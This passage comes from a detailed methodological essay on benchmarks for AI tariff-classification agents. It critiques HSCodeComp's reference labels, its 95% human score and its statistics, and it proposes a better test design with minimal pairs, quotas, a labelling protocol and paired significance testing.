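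A safer method is to have someone write the description after seeing only the importer's letter or the factual part of the ruling, with the code and reasoning removed. A second person can then compare the description with the competing tariff lines and replace any phrase that appears in only one of those lines. Rulings issued after the model's training cutoff are safer still, as long as the agent's search tools cannot reach them.

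### Cases written for the test

A test builder who writes the cases can choose which clause decides each one and vary a single fact while keeping the others fixed. No model will have been trained on these cases before the test is published. Writing them is also the only practical way to get enough examples of rare combinations, such as an exclusion that depends on a borderline use.

Test cases written from scratch tend to be too tidy. An author with heading 8512 in mind will describe a lamp, its battery and its bracket, but leave out the many irrelevant attributes that a seller would add. The agent can then treat every detail as relevant. Changing one fact in a real listing avoids most of this problem, because it keeps the irrelevant details and still lets the author control the point being tested. The altered product must be one that somebody could plausibly sell.

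### Fixing the date of the rules

Another fault in the wafer example is that its reference code, 3818.00.00.00, no longer existed. The US schedule had already split that line into several ten-digit numbers, and USITC's changes for January 2025 included new numbers for polycrystalline silicon and silicon carbide wafers. An agent that consulted the current schedule could not have returned the reference code.

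The committee that revises US statistical numbers normally changes them every 1 January and 1 July, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee*. The committee adds a number when, among other things, the product typically has $1 million in annual trade and at least three firms report shipments in an average month. The last two digits of a US code therefore depend partly on trade volumes. The agent can't work them out from the legal text and has to look them up in the list for the right date.

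HSCodeComp gives conflicting dates for the tariff schedule behind its answers. The limitations section says 30 June 2025, but an appendix says 30 June 2024, and the schedule changed in January 2025. A teak figurine, for example, had the code 4420.11.0000 until the end of 2024 and 4420.11.0030 afterwards, because USITC divided ornaments of tropical wood into mango, teak and other. HSCodeComp has only four items in that chapter, so this change can hardly affect the total score, but a reader who wants to check a disputed answer still needs to know which schedule to use.

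Lan and colleagues argue that a fixed version separates reasoning from changes in outside knowledge, but this holds only if the agent works from that version. Agents with Google Search and a live browser for CROSS may find a newer schedule, or a ruling that CBP has since revoked. The same cutoff date should therefore apply to everything the agent can consult: the schedule, the legal notes, the Explanatory Notes and the rulings. The simplest solution is to save copies of these sources and block access to the live web.

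Changes to the international part of the code are rarer and larger. The 2022 edition of the HS, for example, introduced heading 8524 for flat panel display modules. Zhang and colleagues prefer this heading for a phone's OLED display that HSCodeComp places in heading 8517, as a part of a phone. An agent that relied on rulings from before 2022 would have found no support for their choice.

The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, it contains 299 sets of amendments, which create six headings and 428 subheadings and delete five headings and 172 subheadings. Vaccines move from heading 30.02 to two new headings, one for human medicine and one for other vaccines. Dietary supplements, which have long been hard to classify as either food or medicine, get their own heading, 21.07, and their own legal notes. A new note to Chapter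 39 introduces the concept of "single-use" plastics, so some of HSCodeComp's 55 plastic items may need new codes.

The United States has not yet adopted these changes. USITC's report to the President on them is due in December 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Recommended Modifications in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026). A test built now should specify the 2022 edition and a numbered revision of the US schedule. The new edition will also provide real cases in which the rule changes for the same product.

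### Tagging the cases and setting quotas

To tag a case, a test builder writes down the right code, the most tempting wrong code, and the clause that rules out the wrong one. For the car horn, these are 8512, 8531 and the exclusion at the end of heading 8531. Most of the tags come from Zhang and colleagues' three types of note clause (inclusion, exclusion and priority). The test builder would add tags for residual categories, the GRIs, and exclusions written into the headings themselves. Priority clauses can share a quota with exclusions, since both override a heading that otherwise fits, but they should keep their own tag.

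Deleting the clause and classifying the product again is a useful but unreliable check. Without the exclusion in heading 8531, that heading would compete with 8512 under GRI 3, and the horn might still go to 8512 as the more specific description. Under the actual rules, the exclusion still decides the case because it rules out 8531 before GRI 3 applies.

A case should be tagged as vague only if a competent classifier would have to weigh the facts to decide it. The presence of a vague word isn't enough, because nearly every heading contains one. The horn case, for example, depends on the phrase "of a kind used for", but a car horn clearly qualifies. Two people should tag the cases independently before seeing any agent's answers. Otherwise, they will be tempted to call a case vague because the agents got it wrong.

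Quotas are necessary because random sampling produces too few of the cases that matter most. Suppose an exclusion decides 15% of listings, vague wording affects 10%, and the two are independent. Both would then occur in 1.5% of listings, or about nine of HSCodeComp's 632. Finding 100 would mean reading nearly 6,700 listings.

The plan below is for 400 cases. Each group includes 20 minimal pairs, made by changing one fact in a realistic listing.

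| What decides the case | Example of a minimal pair | From listings | From rulings | Written, in pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion only | Electric horn for a car (8512) or for a factory wall (8531) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Vagueness only | Bicycle light with a steady beam strong enough to ride by (8512.10.20) or too weak for that (8512.10.40) | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Both | LED safety light with straps that fit only handlebars (8512) or a clip that fits almost anything (8531) | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
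| Neither | Man's woven shirt of cotton (6205.20) or of polyester (6205.30) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **130** | **110** | **160** | **400** |

Both cases in a pair get the same tag, even though the exclusion applies to only one of them. Without the factory horn case, an agent could do well in the top row by applying every exclusion it found. The safety light pair is based on CBP decisions from 2012 and 2007, but the real products differed in more than their fastenings.

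With 100 cases in a group and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. That figure assumes independent cases, but the two cases in a pair are not independent. The design can therefore detect a large weakness with exclusions but not a slight one. The average over all 400 cases is also a poor estimate of accuracy in ordinary trade, because the quotas deliberately overrepresent difficult products. A test builder could estimate that accuracy by tagging a few hundred randomly chosen listings by group and weighting the four groups by how often each occurs. It would also be sensible to publish only half of the cases and keep the rest for testing models trained later.

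## Establishing the right answer

Every case in a test needs a reference label, which is the answer counted as correct. A wrong label lowers the score of an agent that applied the rules properly and raises the score of one that made the same mistake as the labellers. A plain cotton shirt is unlikely to be mislabelled, but the exclusions and vague phrases that make a case worth testing also make it easier to label wrongly.

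### How HSCodeComp got its labels

Lan and colleagues recruited 26 tariff classification specialists, who averaged more than five years' experience, and had two of them label each product independently. Each expert read the product's web page, noted the features that matter for classification, then searched CROSS for a ruling on a similar product. If there was one, the expert took its code and checked it on eWTP, a trade website that carries the US schedule. Usually there was none, so the expert applied the tariff using a one-page summary of the GRIs, then checked on eWTP that the code existed.

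If the two experts chose the same code, it became the label. If they differed, a senior expert decided, and products without a consensus were removed from the benchmark. Lan and colleagues don't report how many products went to the senior expert, which would show how often experts disagree. They also don't report how many products were removed, which matters because those were probably borderline cases, and such cases are especially important in a test of vague rules.

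The summary of the GRIs contains two mistakes. In its version of GRI 2(b), an article that keeps its original character after another material is added is classified under the original material, as with a plastic cup on a metal base. The real GRI 2(b) leaves that choice to GRI 3. The summary's first rule also treats six-digit texts as headings, although they apply only under GRI 6. Experienced classifiers may well have ignored both mistakes, but they all worked from the same summary.

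The experts also read the product's web page, while the open-source agents worked from the listing's fields and, by default, could not visit web pages. A label can therefore depend on a fact that the agent never saw. For example, a set of decorative PVC stickers is labelled 3919.10, the code for self-adhesive plastic in rolls up to 20 cm wide. The listing offers 10, 30 or 60 pieces and doesn't mention a roll, but Lan and colleagues describe the product as a roll when they explain why an agent got it wrong, perhaps because the web page showed one.

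### What the recheck measured

As a quality check, another senior expert relabelled a random 10% of the 632 products and disagreed with 2% of the labels, which is presumably one product out of about 63. With a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 8.5%.

On the dataset's web page, Lan and colleagues report "inter-annotator agreement" above 98%. The term normally means how often the original labellers agreed before adjudication, but this figure appears to come from the recheck, which compared a new expert's judgments with the adjudicated labels.

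Even a perfect recheck would show only that the experts are consistent. Experts who learned the same habits and use the same rule sheet can agree on a code that a customs authority would reject. Testing whether the labels are legally correct requires comparing them with an outside authority, such as rulings still in force. Lan and colleagues also don't say whether the senior expert could see the existing labels. Seeing them would have made agreement more likely.

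### The human score of 95.0%

The most quoted comparison from HSCodeComp is between the best agent, which scored 46.8%, and human experts, who scored 95.0%. Lan and colleagues give no protocol for the human score in the October 2025 preprint, the July 2026 paper or the dataset's web page. A reader can't tell who took the test, how many products they classified, what they could look up, or whether they had also worked on the labels.

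The score can't be one person's result on the whole benchmark, because getting 600 of the 632 products right gives 94.9% and getting 601 right gives 95.1%. It could be an average over several people, a result on a smaller sample, or a round estimate. If the people tested came from the same group as the labellers, the score is another measure of consistency. The 48-point gap between experts and agents is therefore weak evidence of how far agents fall short of correct classification, even though the agents' results are well documented.

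The cost figures raise another doubt. Lan and colleagues put expert annotation at about $1.38 per product, which covers two minutes and 26 seconds of work at their rate of $34 an hour. The whole benchmark would have cost $872 and taken just under 26 hours, or about an hour for each of the 26 experts. If the $1.38 covers both labellers, each had little more than a minute per product to read a web page, search CROSS, apply the rules and check the code.

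A practised classifier might manage that for a familiar product, but not for one whose classification depends on a legal note. The $1.38 may not cover all the work. Lan and colleagues say they stopped at 632 products because expert verification is expensive, but at that rate the total would be $872, a small sum for a company like Alibaba.

### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an outside check of the labels. Their group includes researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, staff of the Chinese customs administration and an employee of a technology company in Nanjing. The first-choice six-digit code from their own classification system matched the HSCodeComp label for 406 of the 632 products, and they audited the other 226.

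For each product, a language model first compared the system's code with the label. It was a different model from the one in the system, and its instructions were to judge from the legal notes and Explanatory Notes alone, without reasoning from similar cases. A person with customs training then confirmed or overrode the model's judgement and assigned the product to one of four groups:

| Finding | Products | Share of the 226 |
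|---|---|---|
| The rules favour the system's code | 96 | 42.5% |
| The rules favour the label | 34 | 15.0% |
| Borderline: professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 | 36.7% |
| Fault in the listing or the label | 13 | 5.8% |

If the auditors are right about the first group, 15% of HSCodeComp's labels are wrong at six digits. A senior expert who classified the 63 products in the recheck correctly would then have disagreed with about ten labels, but the expert apparently disagreed with only one. The labellers and the senior expert may share some mistaken readings of the tariff, or the auditors may have been too quick to fault the labels.

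Some labels are clearly wrong. One puts denim jeans in Chapter 61, which covers knitted clothing, although denim is woven. The auditors counted this as a data fault. Another puts self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens in 3926.90, a residual line for plastic articles, although heading 3919 specifically covers self-adhesive film. The benchmark puts the PVC stickers in heading 3919, so it treats self-adhesive plastic inconsistently, which an expert rechecking one product at a time could easily miss.

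### Problems with the audit

Zhang and colleagues are right to call their findings preliminary. They were judging their own system. The human reviewer started from a language model's verdict rather than classifying the product afresh, and people tend to defer to a fluent answer. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the reviewer knew which code came from their system. No second expert repeated the review.

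The choice of cases also favours the system. The auditors checked only disagreements, which can raise a system's score but never lower it. They counted all 406 matches as correct, even though the system and the labellers may have made the same mistake on some of them.

None of the auditors' four groups covers products for which both the label and the system's answer are wrong, either. For a replacement activated-carbon cartridge, the auditors reasoned that a replaceable filter is a part, which belongs in 8421.99. But they upheld the label 8421.39 for the filter element of a car's air conditioning, reasoning that a finished element is a complete filtering apparatus. If the reasoning about the cartridge is right, the car filter's label and the system's answer, a heading for paper, are probably both wrong.

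There is also a mistake in the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues say that if the 96 products and the 13 data faults no longer count against the system, its six-digit accuracy rises from 64.2% to about 85.8%. Their own table gives a lower figure:

(406 + 96 + 13) / 632 = 81.5%

Adding the 83 borderline products gives 94.6%, not the reported 96.2%. Both reported percentages would fit 24 system errors and 66 borderline products, so they may come from an earlier version of the table. They also count the 13 products with data faults as successes, which is generous. Without those products, the system has 502 right out of 619, or 81.1%.

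The published examples contain contradictions as well. Zhang and colleagues print about two dozen cases and offer the full record on request. They list five of these as errors by their system, but the explanations for two of the five don't fit:

- Item 569 is a bicycle padlock. The label is 8301.40 and the system chose 8301.10. The explanation is that 8301.10 specifically names padlocks, which supports the system.
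- Item 606 is a wire-mesh basket. The label is 7326.90 and the system chose 7326.20, for articles of iron or steel wire. The explanation supports 7326.20 but criticizes the system for choosing 7326.90.

Either the auditors put these products in the wrong group or someone swapped the two codes. If the codes are right as printed, both products should be counted in the system's favor. That would barely change the totals, but these are two of the only five cases that a reader can check.

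The auditors also worked in a different setting from the labellers. HSCodeComp uses US codes, and the United States interprets its tariff partly through CBP's rulings, but the auditors' model had instructions not to reason from cases. Countries can interpret the same six-digit text differently, as with the bicycle lamps. A US specialist might therefore consider some of the 96 products borderline, or even correctly labelled.

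Finally, the audit stops at six digits, while HSCodeComp's headline scores use all ten. The last four digits need checking too. For example, one kitchen knife is listed as "for butchers" and has an imitation-wood handle. Lan and colleagues describe 8211.92.2000 as the code for kitchen and butcher knives, but their reference code is 8211.92.9030, which they describe as other fixed-blade knives. Going by those descriptions, the label looks wrong, though it may be right if they shortened the tariff's wording. But the agent's reasoning, which they present as correct, also assumes that an imitation-wood handle isn't plastic, and such handles often are.

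### Three contested labels

The three products below come from cases that Lan and colleagues chose to illustrate agents' mistakes. The researchers were presumably confident in the labels for these cases, so the labels are worth comparing with the tariff.

#### The GPS dog collar

This collar uses GPS to track a dog and triggers an alert when the dog crosses a virtual boundary. The candidate headings are 8526, which includes "radio navigational aid apparatus", and 8543, the residual heading for electrical apparatus with individual functions.

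It isn't even clear which code is the collar's label. Lan and colleagues use the collar to show that an agent did worse after receiving the summary of the GRIs, but they give two conflicting accounts of the case. In the box that describes it, the reference code is 8526.91.0040, which the agent chose without the summary before wrongly moving to 8543 with it. In their analysis, the agent correctly chose 8543 without the summary and wrongly moved to 8526 with it. Zhang and colleagues, who were working with the benchmark's data, give the label as 8543.70, so the analysis probably has the right label.

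Zhang and colleagues argue that the correct heading is 8526, because the collar's principal function is finding a position by radio. Lan and colleagues' analysis supports 8543, because the collar's essential character is keeping a dog within bounds and GPS is only the means. Essential character is the wrong test here because 8543 is a residual heading, which is excluded before GRI 3 applies if 8526 covers the collar.

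Under Note 3 to Section XVI, whether heading 8526 covers the collar depends on its principal function. A collar that only reported the dog's position would be a strong candidate for 8526. This one also acts on the position, and the paper's short description doesn't make clear which function is the main one. If the alert is just a sound, heading 8531 (sound signalling apparatus) is a third possibility that neither group discusses. The agent cited a CBP ruling on GPS pet locators, NY N006896, but a locator need not have a boundary function. The collar is best treated as borderline, although the auditors counted it in favour of their system.

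#### The camera half-case

The second product is a half-case for an Olympus camera, made of PU leather, a polyurethane imitation of leather. Its label is 3926.90.9989, a residual line for articles of plastics. According to Lan and colleagues, an agent went wrong when it searched under heading 4202, which names camera cases, and overlooked that PU is a plastic.

That reason doesn't hold, because heading 4202 isn't limited to leather. It has a US line for handbags with an outer surface of plastic sheeting, and Lan and colleagues themselves accept a 4202 code for a shoulder bag made of acrylic and ABS plastic. Note 2 to Chapter 39, the plastics chapter, excludes containers of heading 4202, so if the half-case is a camera case within the meaning of 4202, it can't go in 3926, whatever plastic it is made of. CBP seems to have classified at least one plastic case under 4202, since *cbp rulings past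 2012*, a table that a language model extracted from rulings, lists a moulded plastic tool case in 4202.99.

A better argument for the label, which Lan and colleagues don't make, comes from *Otter Products v. United States* (2016). A US appeals court held that protective phone cases were not "similar containers" under heading 4202, partly because the phone remains usable inside the case, and upheld their classification as other articles of plastics. The same reasoning could apply to a half-case, which covers the lower part of a camera and leaves the lens and controls free. But it may not apply, because the heading names camera cases and not phone cases. The label could be right, but a ruling on half-cases would be needed to settle it.

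#### The diabetic alert bracelet

The third product is a silicone bracelet marked "Type 2 Diabetic", again labelled 3926.90.9989. An agent chose 7117.90.7500, which covers plastic imitation jewellery. Lan and colleagues argue that the medical warning gives the bracelet its essential character, and that "function over form" therefore excludes it from Chapter 71.

The GRIs contain no general principle of function over form. The essential-character test in GRI 3(b) doesn't apply either, because the bracelet is a single article of one material. Lan and colleagues also write that such an article is "legally excluded" from Chapter 71, but cite no note excluding it.

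The notes favour heading 7117, imitation jewellery, instead. The notes to Chapter 71 define imitation jewellery by reference to "small objects of personal adornment" and give bracelets as an example. Note 2 to Chapter 39 excludes imitation jewellery from the plastics chapter. The remaining question is whether people wear this bracelet as adornment. The seller lists it under fashion jewellery, calls its style "trendy" and enters "None" under function. There is still some doubt, because some people may wear it so that a paramedic will notice it.

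The October 2025 preprint shows that the agent also cited three CBP rulings. The agent described one, H015873, as placing a medical ID bracelet under 7117.90.75. Language models sometimes misreport rulings, so anyone correcting the benchmark should read the original first. If the description is accurate, the ruling is close to decisive. Even without the ruling, the benchmark's label is probably in the wrong chapter.

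### How often experts disagree

These cases may limit how high any classifier could score. If competent professionals would give different codes for one product in eight, no labelling procedure can produce a single right answer for every product.

The audit found 83 borderline products, or 13% of HSCodeComp, which is a rough estimate of how common such products are. The estimate depends heavily on one reviewer's opinion. It may also be too low for ordinary listings, because nobody looked for borderline products among the 406 matches and the labelling process had already removed products the experts did not agree on.

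There is little evidence from outside the benchmark. In *Customs tariff classification and the use of assistive technologies* (2024), Grainger cites an estimate by Canada's Auditor General that 20% of goods were misclassified in 2015–16. But this estimate covers actual imports, where mistakes may come from carelessness, poor descriptions or an incentive to pay less duty. Two experts who study the same product carefully might disagree much less often, though they might not, because the products that reach experts tend to be difficult.

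CBP's reversals, such as the one on foot warmers, show that trained officials disagree too. They don't show how often officials disagree, because CBP reconsiders only some rulings, usually ones that someone has reason to question.

Researchers could measure agreement directly by giving the same products to independent classifiers and reporting how often their first answers matched. No such study seems to have been published. Lan and colleagues could calculate this from their own records, since two experts independently classified every product in HSCodeComp. The share of answers that matched before adjudication, at each level of the code, would be more informative than the 95.0% score.

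### A better labelling protocol

Most of these problems are avoidable at moderate cost. For a test like the 400-case plan above, the following procedure would make the labels easier to trust and to correct:

1. Give the labellers exactly the product information and dated rule text that the agent will have. If a decisive fact is missing, they should report it, so that the test builder can add the fact or drop the case.
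2. Combine the labelling with the tagging described earlier, so that two people, working independently, each quote the clause behind their code. A labeller who had to quote a clause excluding the diabetic bracelet from Chapter 71 would probably have noticed the problem.
3. Mix in about 50 products that have rulings in force, and hide the rulings. The labellers' accuracy on these products measures agreement with a customs authority, which agreement among colleagues cannot do.
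4. Send disagreements to an adjudicator who sees the written reasons but not the names. The adjudicator may choose a code or declare the case borderline, listing every defensible code and the question on which they divide. Keep borderline cases in a class of their own, because they need different scoring, and publish how often the labellers agreed before adjudication.
5. Test human performance with experts who took no part in the labelling. Give them the same materials as the agents, and report the number of people, the number of cases and the time they took.
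6. Once agents have taken the test, have outsiders audit a sample of the answers that matched the labels as well as those that didn't. Where the codes differ, show them in random order without saying which is the label, and let the auditor reject both.

The last step need not take much work. If Zhang and colleagues had checked a random sample of 100 of their 406 matches and found no errors, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the matches, or roughly 12 products, were wrong.

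## Scoring the answers and reading the published scores

The simplest scoring method is exact match, which gives the agent 1 if its code equals the reference label and 0 otherwise. Lan and colleagues first extract one code from each answer and put it in a standard format, presumably so that dots and spaces don't affect the score.

Exact match is a harsh measure because it gives no partial credit. An agent that puts a bicycle lamp under signalling instead of lighting scores 0, the same as one that puts it among toys. An agent that reports a missing fact instead of giving a code, or that makes up a code, also scores 0. Zhang and colleagues warn that models readily make up codes, since any string of digits looks valid. A test builder should therefore count non-existent codes and refusals separately from wrong codes.

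### Accuracy by level

Scoring the first two, four, six, eight and ten digits separately shows how far down the tariff an agent gets. For *n* products:

```
accuracy at level k    = products with the first k digits right / n
conditional accuracy   = accuracy at level k / accuracy at the level above
```

If an agent gets the chapter right for 80 of 100 products and the heading right for 60, its heading accuracy is 60% and its conditional accuracy at the heading is 75%.

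A code that is right to six digits is also right to four, so accuracy can never rise from one level to the next. Even an agent that was equally good at every level would show a steady fall. Lan and colleagues treat the steady fall in their scores as a sign that agents struggle deeper in the tariff, but the fall alone doesn't show this. A better guide to where an agent struggles is conditional accuracy, the share of codes correct at one level that are also correct at the next.

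Top-3 accuracy gives credit if any of an agent's top three codes matches the label, which helps show whether an agent that chose the wrong category had still found the right one. Pair accuracy gives credit for a minimal pair only if both answers are right. On pairs like the car horn and the factory horn, an agent that applies every exclusion it finds would have 50% accuracy but zero pair accuracy.

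### The right code for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues call an answer correct if the code is right and grounded if the cited authority supports it. They take this distinction from a study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. They report that the study found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, although both tools retrieve legal sources before answering.

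For the car horn, one agent might return 8512 and cite the exclusion at the end of heading 8531. Another might return 8512 under GRI 3(a), because that heading has the more specific description. Exact-match scoring gives both full marks, but the second agent never applied the exclusion. It would misclassify goods that an exclusion removes from the more specific heading.

A marker can check whether an answer is grounded by asking whether the quoted text appears in the dated rules, applies to the product, and rules out the tempting wrong code recorded in the case's tag. A program can do the first check, but the other two usually need an expert, who should accept any valid route to the code. The test builder can then report the share of all answers that are both correct and grounded.

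This measures the quality of the justification, which matters to a customs officer who has to review it. It doesn't prove that the rule produced the answer, because a model can choose a code first and find a rule for it afterwards. Minimal pairs are better evidence that the agent used the rule, since an agent that ignores it will tend to miss the change between the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues' workflow quotes the relevant notes word for word, but they don't report how often the quotations support the codes. Lan and colleagues score only the codes. So the published results don't show how often a system used the right rule.

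### The only score from a 2026 model

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus seems to be the newest model with a published HSCodeComp score. Zhang and colleagues ran it in their fixed workflow in May 2026, and it got 75.0% of headings and 64.2% of subheadings right across all 632 products. The workflow uses the Chinese tariff, so the run produced no score for the US national digits.

The best agent from 2025 scored 72.1% and 62.4% at the same levels. With samples of this size, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also inexact, because the model ran with its extended reasoning turned off and the workflow had already gone through several versions. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they used these 632 products to improve the workflow. If they did, its score would be too favourable.

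The workflow's top-3 accuracy was 91.5% for headings and 78.3% for subheadings. For about one product in six, the labelled heading was in the final three but not in first place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these errors occur mostly in borderline decisions where several headings are defensible. They also write that the model tends to miss priority rules when ranking, which would make many of the errors plain mistakes. We can't tell from top-3 accuracy which explanation is right.

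They also report that a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same subheading as Qwen3.6-plus for 77.4% of products. This agreement rate doesn't establish how accurate the smaller model is. The two models differed on 143 products, so the smaller one's accuracy could be anywhere from 42%, if the larger model was right on all 143, to 87%, if the smaller one was right on all of them.

Nobody seems to have published a ten-digit score for a model released after GPT-5. The scores below come from 2025 models and shouldn't be taken as a measure of what current models can do.

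### The 2025 scores, level by level

GPT-5 got the best ten-digit score, 46.83%, with product images in SmolAgents, an open-source framework for building agents. With images but no tools, it scored 29.27%. The table's accuracies and its conditional accuracies down to six digits come from Lan and colleagues. The last two rows of conditional accuracy are calculated from the accuracies.

| Level | Accuracy, no tools | Accuracy, SmolAgents | Conditional, no tools | Conditional, SmolAgents |
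|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter (2 digits) | 82.12% | 82.06% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Heading (4) | 70.89% | 72.06% | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Subheading (6) | 59.97% | 62.38% | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| US rate line (8) | 41.46% | 52.38% | 69.1% | 84.0% |
| US statistical line (10) | 29.27% | 46.83% | 70.6% | 89.4% |

Down to six digits, the two systems are almost equal, and the small differences are within chance. Tools made a large difference only at the national digits. Among products with the right subheading, SmolAgents also got the last four digits right 75.1% of the time, against 48.8% for GPT-5 alone. (These are slightly different sets of products, because each system got different subheadings right, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain.)

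Counts of where each system first went wrong show the same pattern. GPT-5 on its own and SmolAgents each made their first error at the chapter level on 113 products. SmolAgents made 112 fewer errors overall, and the national digits accounted for 96 of that difference.

Lan and colleagues say that accuracy declines most steeply at the national digits, where the rules become highly specific to the country, but that is true of GPT-5 alone. The decline looks steep for SmolAgents only because Lan and colleagues treat the last four digits as one step, while each earlier step covers two. Splitting that step at eight digits gives conditional accuracies of 84.0% and 89.4%, similar to those for headings and subheadings. The best agent was weakest at the chapter, the first and broadest decision.

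Many exclusions and priority rules, including those for the bicycle lamps and the plastic filament, apply when an agent chooses the chapter and heading. The last four digits depend more on looking things up, so most of the 17.6-point gain from tools is weak evidence that agents applied the rules better. Some of the gain may still come from applying rules, because national lines also contain exclusions and vague words.

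Tools may still help agents apply exclusions, even though scores at the heading level did not improve. Agents may have gained on products that depend on an exclusion and lost on others, but HSCodeComp has no tags to separate the two groups. Doubtful labels could also hide some improvement.

Other models partly follow the pattern. Without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-digit accuracy rose from 23.4% to 34.5% when Lan and colleagues put it in SmolAgents, but its subheading accuracy fell slightly, from 58.5% to 57.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both, from 11.9% to 33.7% on ten digits and from 44.9% to 54.1% on subheadings. Tools may improve subheading accuracy more when the model starts out weaker at it.

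The chapter score alone is a poor measure of a model's ability to finish the task. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77.2% of chapters right without tools, only five points below GPT-5, but it got only 1.3% of ten-digit codes right.

Lan and colleagues also write that agent frameworks consistently outperform models on their own, but Cognitive Kernel, one of their six frameworks, is an exception. Without images, it scored 26.4% with GPT-5, while GPT-5 alone scored 29.0%. The other frameworks' text-only results with GPT-5 ranged from 35.4% for WebSailor to 42.7% for SmolAgents.

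The best agent's five percentages all correspond to whole numbers of products if the total is 630, but none do for 632, so two products may have dropped out of that run. A total of 630 would mean the agent got 295 ten-digit codes right. Counting the two missing products as wrong would lower its ten-digit score only to 46.7%.

### How much of a score is chance

A different sample of similar listings would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to estimate how different. For a score *p* on *n* independent products, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is:

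```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For the best agent, the standard error is √(0.468 × 0.532 / 632), or 0.0198, so the interval is 46.8% plus or minus 3.9 points. Lan and colleagues got the same interval, 42.9% to 50.7%, by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the results and measuring how much the score varies. The interval doesn't account for wrong labels or for differences between one platform's products and products traded worldwide.

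Lan and colleagues argue that 632 products are enough because the interval narrowed by only 0.21 points when they increased the sample from 600 to 632. They call this "statistical equilibrium". But adding 5% more products narrows an interval by about 2.5% at any sample size, so the small change doesn't show that more products would be of little use, and four times as many would halve the interval.

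HSCodeComp also understates its precision. It compares the full width of its interval, 7.78 points, with plus-or-minus figures of 8.2 and 8.7 points from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. The comparable figure for HSCodeComp is half that width, or 3.9 points.

Agents can also give different answers about the same product on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this source of error. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs don't increase *n*, which counts questions.

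Minimal pairs need similar care because the two cases in each pair are related. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. Suppose an agent scores 50% on 20 pairs. Treating the 40 cases as independent gives a standard error of 7.9 points. If the agent always gets both cases in a pair right or both wrong, the correct figure is 11.2 points, as if there were only 20 cases. If it always gets exactly one right, the standard error is zero, because any set of such pairs would give 50%.

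### Comparing two systems on the same products

When two systems classify the same products, they tend to get the same ones right. A paired test accounts for this by comparing their answers product by product. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which ignores products that both systems got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the first system got right, and *c* the number that only the second got right. If the systems are equally good, each product that only one of them got right is equally likely to count toward *b* or *c*.

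When *b* + *c* is below 25, Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, calculates the exact coin-toss probability. For larger numbers, the library uses an approximation:

```
χ² = ( |b − c| − 1 )² / (b + c)
```

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that equally good systems would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty.

Lan and colleagues publish enough detail to try this on GPT-5 alone and SmolAgents, both without images. GPT-5 got 183 products right and SmolAgents 270. According to their chart, SmolAgents corrected 113 of GPT-5's errors and made 25 new ones. That would give 271, so the chart probably omits one new error. With 26 new errors, χ² is 86² / 139, or about 53. If the systems were equally good, the chance of such a result would be less than one in a trillion. The gain is 13.8 points, plus or minus 3.5. Treating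 the two scores as coming from separate samples would widen the margin to 5.2.

Totals can also hide changes in individual answers. Adding images to GPT-5 without tools raised its score by just two products, from 183 to 185, but about 80 products changed between right and wrong. Lan and colleagues report that images corrected 6.42% of answers (about 41 products) and made 6.17% wrong (about 39). The test gives no evidence that images helped overall.

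The HSCodeComp results don't include these item-level counts for most comparisons, but the totals still limit which differences could be significant. Without images, SmolAgents got 270 products right and AWorld, another framework, got 261. This lead is significant only if 17 or fewer products were answered correctly by just one of the two frameworks (at 17, the split would be 13 for SmolAgents and 4 for AWorld). GPT-5 with and without images differed on about 80 products, so two separate frameworks would probably differ on far more than 17.

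Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The best agent's interval (42.9% to 50.7%) overlaps with AWorld's (37.5% to 45.1%), but their scores differ by 5.53 points with a margin of 5.47, so the difference is just significant even without pairing.

That result is less convincing because seven agent results allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance if all the agents were equally good. Chandrahas applies Holm's correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The gap between the best agent and AWorld wouldn't meet that threshold in an unpaired test, though it might in a paired one. In Chandrahas's example, nine models took a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

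### The comparison with commercial agents

Lan and colleagues conclude in their preprint that open-source agents follow rules better than commercial ones. They compared the open-source agents SmolAgents and AWorld with the commercial agents Gemini Deep Research, Manus and Grok DeepSearch. The commercial agents had no public interface for automated testing, so the researchers ran them by hand on only 49 products.

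The usual formula for error bars is unreliable with so few products. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it typically makes the bars much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples.

| System | Score | Products right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolAgents (GPT-5) | 42.86% | 21 | 30% to 57% |
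| AWorld (GPT-5) | 42.86% | 21 | 30% to 57% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 40.81% | 20 | 28% to 55% |
| Manus | 30.61% | 15 | 20% to 45% |
| Grok DeepSearch | 26.53% | 13 | 16% to 40% |

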